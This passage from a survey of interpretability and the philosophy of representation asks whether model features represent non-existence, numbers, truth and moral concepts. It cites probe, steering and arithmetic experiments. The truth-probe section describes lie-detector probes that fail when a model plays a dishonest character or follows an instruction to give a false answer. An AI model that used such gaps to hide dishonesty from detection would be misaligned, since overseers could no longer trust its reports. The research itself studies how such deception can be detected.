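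In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used labels closer to existence. They asked the same small chat model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One sparse autoencoder unit fired on 88% of the invented cases and none of the real ones, so whether it fires gives 0.72 bits of information about which group a question belongs to. The unit may not represent non-existence, though, because another part of the network that separated invented from real entities also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the signal tracks how much the model has learned about something.

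Amplifying their unit by up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more often, whereas amplifying the unit that Ferrando and colleagues found did. This may be because the ineffective unit was in layer 22 of 26, while the most discriminating units in the earlier study were in the middle layers. Either way, a unit can carry most of the available information about whether a name is invented without controlling how the model responds.

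A model may represent little about an invented person beyond the name. *Contrastive Projection* compares Phi-2's activations for real and made-up people by converting the differences into words. Nikola Tesla's name produced "alternating", as in alternating current, while the name of the made-up inventor Ludvig von Vogelkirche produced only fragments such as "Vog" and "von". The model still confidently credited Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. The comparison used only a few pairs of names, and the method can miss weak signals. The made-up people were also invented for the experiment. Famous fictional characters would be a different case, because the training data contains many statements about what they do.

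*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It counts a concept as non-existent if its name never appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so Santa Claus and the planet Vulcan count as existing because people have written about them. Six models treated the invented concepts as real 33% of the time when asked what they meant, but only 16% of the time when asked whether they existed. Across models and types of question, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.78) and much less with the rate for common ones (0.31). The study measured only the models' answers, but its results fit the evidence that models' internal signals track familiarity.

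One study does separate well-known fiction from fresh inventions. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested 21 models on true statements after showing them 100 statements of another kind. Some were fictional, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used new names, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The table gives the median share of true statements that models had previously accepted but no longer did:

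| Statements shown first | City locations | Word definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| New names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional statements that are true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The new names disturbed the models' judgments much more than the fictional ones did, although both kinds name things that don't exist. When the researchers instead retrained a probe to count such statements as true, the effects were much smaller (under 2% for cities) and the order was less consistent. They had no direct record of what the models were trained on, so they estimated familiarity from how the statements were constructed and from the probabilities the models assigned to the words in them.

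Their labels recorded truth in the real world, so "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" got the same label, "neither true nor false", as the statement about Norminsk, although only the Bikini Bottom statement is true within a story. They separately marked whether statements were true within a story, but the experiment measured what happened to other beliefs, not whether any feature represented Bikini Bottom. To separate non-existence from unfamiliarity, researchers would need to compare fictional places with real ones that are equally familiar to the models.

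## Numbers, logic, truth and moral concepts

If unicorns existed, they would be ordinary animals, so it's clear how one could set off a feature. But the number seven has no location and causes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for the symbols "+", which stands for the addition function, and "¬" ("not"), which stands for the function that swaps true and false. A mental version of either symbol can't have a causal connection to its function, because functions are abstract objects.

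Facts about numbers don't change with the input. A variable for whether seven is prime therefore has zero entropy, as does a variable for whether a real unicorn is present.

Researchers can avoid the zero by labelling inputs instead of facts. A photograph may or may not show seven horses, and the answer to a sum may or may not be 7. If the answers 0 to 9 are equally common, "the answer is 7" has an entropy of 0.469 bits, the same as "horse" in the original collection of photographs. A feature can then carry information about whether the answer is 7, but there is a further problem that no choice of inputs can solve.

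### Concepts that always get the same label

Among whole numbers, "equal to 7" and "prime and between 6 and 10" both apply to 7 and to nothing else, since 8 and 9 aren't prime. Let Z be the label for "equal to 7" and Z′ the label for "prime and between 6 and 10". The two labels agree on every possible input, so every table of counts for Z is also the table for Z′. For any feature F:

I(Z;F) = I(Z′;F)

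The same is true of usable information, code length, F1 and the averages that LEACE makes equal, because they are all calculated from activations and labels. Researchers cannot use any such measure to determine which of the two concepts a feature represents.

"Equal to 7" and "prime and between 6 and 10" give every whole number the same label, so adding more numbers to the dataset can't make their scores differ. The disjunction problem is milder, because "horse" and "horse or cow at night" give different labels to a photograph of a cow at night, and adding such photographs at least changes the scores.

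Intervening on the computation might distinguish two networks that have the same outputs but different features. Suppose that one network has a feature for primes and another for numbers between 6 and 10, and outputs "yes" when both are active. A second network has a single feature that is active only on 7. Both networks output "no" for 8 and for 5. If we run the first network on 8 but overwrite its prime feature with the value it has on 5, both of its features are active and it outputs "yes". Copying the second network's feature from 5 to 8 leaves its output at "no", because that feature is inactive on both numbers.

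The swap works because it puts the first network into a state that no whole number produces, as if 8 were prime. It also depends on restricting the alignment, since a flexible enough alignment could find a "prime" variable in the second network too. The swap shows how each network reaches its answer. This bears on what the network represents only if the way a network computes and uses a state helps determine its content, which purely informational accounts deny.

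### Limiting informational accounts to concrete concepts

One could reply that informational conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. This reply looked ad hoc for unicorns, but it's more reasonable for numbers. Numbers can't cause anything, so they belong to a separate class of objects, and representations of them could get their content in some other way.

The reply doesn't solve the problem of equivalent concepts, though. Yetman allows the represented property to be anything, including an aspect of the system's inputs. A feature that fires on 7 and helps a network pick out 7 carries information about "equal to 7" that the network uses. The same is true of "prime and between 6 and 10", so Yetman's conditions seem to imply that the feature represents both. A defender of informational accounts therefore also has to limit them to concepts that aren't abstract, and needs another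 theory for those that are.

### Conceptual role

In a *conceptual role* theory, the content of a state depends on which inputs and other states lead to it, and which states and outputs it leads to. For example, a state means "p and q" if the system moves to it from p and q together, and moves from it to p and to q. The theory doesn't require the state to have a causal link to the abstract function "and".

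*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes features in a similar two-sided way, although it is about understanding rather than content. A language model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if doing so helps it predict what comes next. A feature therefore has one role in sorting inputs and another in selecting outputs.

Two states can have different roles even when their labels always agree. For example, 7 is the only prime between 6 and 10, but a state for 7 might follow from 3 + 4 and lead to 8 when the system adds 1, while a state for "prime and between 6 and 10" might follow from a check for divisors. The swap between 8 and 5 detects this kind of difference.

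The standard objection is that a system could have all the right roles without referring to anything. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the speakers. It follows the signal for "coconut" with the right signals, but it has never connected that signal with a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages.

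In a smaller example from logic, a component's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. The component computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but "or" if "high" stands for false, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. The transitions are the same in both cases, so, as with causal abstraction, the roles determine what is represented only once the inputs and outputs have meanings.

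The octopus thought experiment raises a more serious objection for coconuts than for numbers. People can represent the number seven without ever having had contact with it, so lack of contact can't be what prevents the octopus from representing it.

### Structural correspondence

A *structural correspondence* is a match between two sets of relations. Take a set of internal states with a relation R, such as "is more active than", and a set of things with a relation S, such as "is greater than". A map f assigns a thing to each state. It preserves the structure if, for every pair of states v₁ and v₂:

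R(v₁, v₂) if and only if S(f(v₁), f(v₂))

If four states with activations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, then according to a structural theory the third state represents 3 because of its position in the whole pattern. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes an isomorphism, in which every state maps to a different thing, from a homomorphism, in which two states can map to the same thing. Mallory prefers to define structural representation with homomorphisms, since there is no reason a system of representation shouldn't contain duplicates.

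But such matches are very common. The four activations also correspond to the finishing order of four runners or the heights of four mountains. If we allow any relation, they correspond to any four objects, because we can list the pairs we need and call the list a relation. Williams therefore argues that if structural correspondence were enough for representation, every structure would be a representation, with almost no limit on what it represented.

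The usual remedy is to require that the system exploit the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how well the two structures match. Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and in several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short route while the rat stays still. Mallory similarly holds that a relation between states represents something only if some operation acts on that relation. In language models, the attention mechanism acts on relations between activations by computing products of pairs of them.

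Even when a system exploits the relations among its states, more than one structure may fit them. If a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so states that a system uses to add 3 and 4 fit the numbers 6 and 8 just as well. Fewer structures fit when the system uses its number states in more ways. If it also multiplied 3 and 4 to get 12, the doubled numbers would no longer fit, because doubling 12 gives 24, but 6 × 8 is 48.

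### How language models add

Numbers are a favourable case for both theories because arithmetic specifies exactly which roles and relations a number should have. The earliest evidence came from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that these networks generalised to new sums when their internal representations of the numbers formed a circle.

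Numbers can be added as angles on a circle. If 0 is at 0 degrees and each number is 36 degrees past the one before, the positions repeat every ten numbers. Then 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. A circle with a period of 2 shows whether the answer is odd or even, and one with a period of 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position.

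Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers in a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle. They described each number by nine quantities: a position along a straight line and two coordinates on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

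They then tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. Suppose the model is working on 30 + 5. The researchers overwrite its activations at "30" with the values that the fitted helix gives for 7, and measure how much the score for "12" rises. For comparison, they copied the model's actual activations for 7, or only the part of them along the nine directions in which activations vary most. These are the increases at the most effective layer:

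| Task | All activations | Helix | Nine directions of greatest variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix did nearly as well as all the activations together, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix when it adds. But the helix did worse than the nine directions on division, multiplication and solving the equation, so it probably isn't the model's whole representation of a number.

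*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows why researchers have to check whether a model uses a structure they find in it. Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could move six steps around it. At the end of the question, information about the answer appears by layer 18, but the circle of months can't be detected reliably there until layers 22 to 25.

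The main evidence comes from copying activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly. Copying them from a question about August into a sum made it answer 14. Copies in this direction produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model mistakenly added 100 to it, and never made the name of a month more likely.

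This is close to a real test of equivalent concepts. Among questions whose sums are at most 12, "the answer is March" and "the sum is 3" always get the same label, so labels couldn't show which of them the activations in layer 18 represent. The swap could show this, because a state that represents March should make the model more likely to write "March". Larger sums give the same result. Although 3 and 15 both lead to March, the model wrote different numbers for them after the swap.

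The paper also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model assigned more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Repeating patterns in a model's activations for numbers are much weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including old word vectors. The patterns appeared even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers, and such a count doesn't represent arithmetic.

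Fu and colleagues also trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer (the usual design for language models) and about 0 on an LSTM, although the pattern with period 10 was stronger in the LSTM. They prove that such a pattern is necessary for a linear probe to work but not sufficient. On an ordinary number line from 0 to 999, for example, the numbers ending in 3 average 498 and those ending in 4 average 499, so there is some pattern with period 10. But the two groups are interleaved, so a linear probe can hardly separate them.

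The results on months are evidence that the circles in language models represent numbers rather than written digits. "August" contains no digits, yet the model treats it as 8 in the same calculation that it uses for ordinary sums. The circles could still represent digits, since periods of 5 and 10 suit the decimal system. None of these experiments tested whether a model connects 7 with being prime, so they support only the claim that the model represents 7 for addition.

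### What truth probes track

Truth is abstract too, but researchers can label statements as true or false, and the label varies between statements. A *truth probe* is a linear probe trained on these labels, and its weights define a "truth direction".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They limited "truth" to the correctness of clear, uncontroversial factual statements. They made Llama 2 models treat false statements as true and true ones as false by changing activations along the directions they found with the probes.

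True statements are often more probable as text than false ones. For the statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave them. For the same statements with "not" added, the correlation was −0.63. For example, "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false.

Suppose that half of the statements in a set about cities and countries are true, as are half of their negations, and that a feature fires whenever a statement pairs a city with its own country. The feature carries 1 bit about truth in either set alone, because it fires only on true statements in the original set and only on false ones in the negated set. In an equal mixture of the two sets it carries zero bits, because a statement is equally likely to be true whether or not the feature fires. Marks and Tegmark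 therefore trained some of their probes on statements together with their negations.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on ordinary statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking scores 0. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, which suggests that by then the model represented truth separately from wording.

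Those probes still transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations carried information about the truth of the longer statements, but along a different direction. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions considerably.

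In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical statements) worked well on the others. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which they counted as true. A probe that accepts this statement isn't tracking what is true of the actual world, unless we read the statement as implicitly including "in the story".

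The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe that tracked literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations near 1, so these probes tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on all of the data did well on everything. But steering the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along a general truth direction made it slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones, while most directions specific to one kind of data made it slightly better. The general direction may therefore carry information about truth that the model doesn't use.

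von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly what such probes track. They built sets of answers in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer. In the last, the right answer breaks a formatting instruction: the model has to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

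| Training data for the probe | False answer more probable | Character believes false answer | False answer follows instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

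The probes trained on simple statements nearly always ranked an obedient wrong answer above a disobedient right one, though they weren't just tracking probability. Seven of the eight older probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The eighth did well on it but scored 0 when the character believed the false answer. The new probe, in the last row, succeeded because its training data separated truth from obedience. Passing these tests doesn't rule out other confusions. In a different model, one older probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.17 when the model played a character who denies established facts.

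Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play historical figures and tested statements that are false today, some of which the figure would have accepted and others, on the same topics, that the figure would have rejected. The truth scores of the accepted falsehoods held up better than those of the rejected ones for all 15 characters, both with prompting and with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores therefore depend partly on who would believe a statement. Even so, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, the accepted falsehoods averaged only 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for true statements accepted both in the figure's time and today.

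A statement's true-or-false label can be factually correct without matching what a model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a statement about Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau, when the city never appeared in the model's training data. The statement is true or false, but the model may represent it as neither. A probe score of 0.5 could then mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't distinguish true from false in that part of the activation space.

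The argument from equivalent concepts has a practical version for truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth somebody knows, so if the labels contain no mistakes, "true" and "what well-informed people accept" get the same label on every training statement. The two concepts differ on undiscovered facts, which nobody can label yet. Tests with popular misconceptions can show that a probe tracks more than common belief, but they can't show whether it tracks truth or expert opinion.

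### Labels for harm and fairness

The labels for moral concepts are people's judgements. Ying and colleagues took their ethical statements from a dataset of everyday moral judgements and defined "ethical truth" as behaviour that is generally recognised as ethical. For example, "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true, although it isn't about any particular speaker or trial. Probes trained on ordinary facts still transferred to these statements, so the different types of statement may share a property closer to "acceptable" than to "true".

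When researchers measure how much information a feature carries about fairness, the variable Z is usually "people judged this unfair". Suppose two groups label the same passages, each group calls half of them unfair, and the groups disagree on 10%. A feature that matches the first group's labels perfectly carries 1 bit about them, but only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the second group's labels. Both numbers are correct, but we can't use them to determine which group is right about fairness.

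Recent studies mostly use labels from moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few broad kinds. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes linear probes for six of these, including care/harm and fairness/cheating, at each of a model's 16 layers. Each probe learns to distinguish sentences tagged with one concern from matched neutral sentences. A good score on care/harm therefore shows that the activations carry information about whether a sentence raises that concern. It doesn't show that the model distinguishes care from harm, let alone that it can identify harmful acts.

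The direction researchers find also depends on the dataset they choose. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used three sets of moral and neutral texts, one each on concrete actions, fables and everyday judgements, and found three distinguishable directions in the language model OLMo 3. The direction from the set about actions accounted for only 7.5% of the variance in the differences between paired texts. A researcher who used only one set might have called its direction "the moral direction".

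*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the relations among such directions match those among human judgements, and that steering along the directions reliably shifts a model's moral answers. This is evidence of causal influence and of a structural correspondence, but the correspondence is again with human judgement.

How much this matters depends on what fairness is. If an act is unfair only because a community judges it so, the community's labels define the concept, and information about the labels is information about unfairness. Some social concepts, such as legal tender, seem to work this way. But if a whole community can be wrong about fairness, its labels will contain any mistakes it makes. Annotators in a society that accepted slavery might have labelled it fair, and a feature that matched their labels perfectly would have scored 100% despite misclassifying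 slavery.
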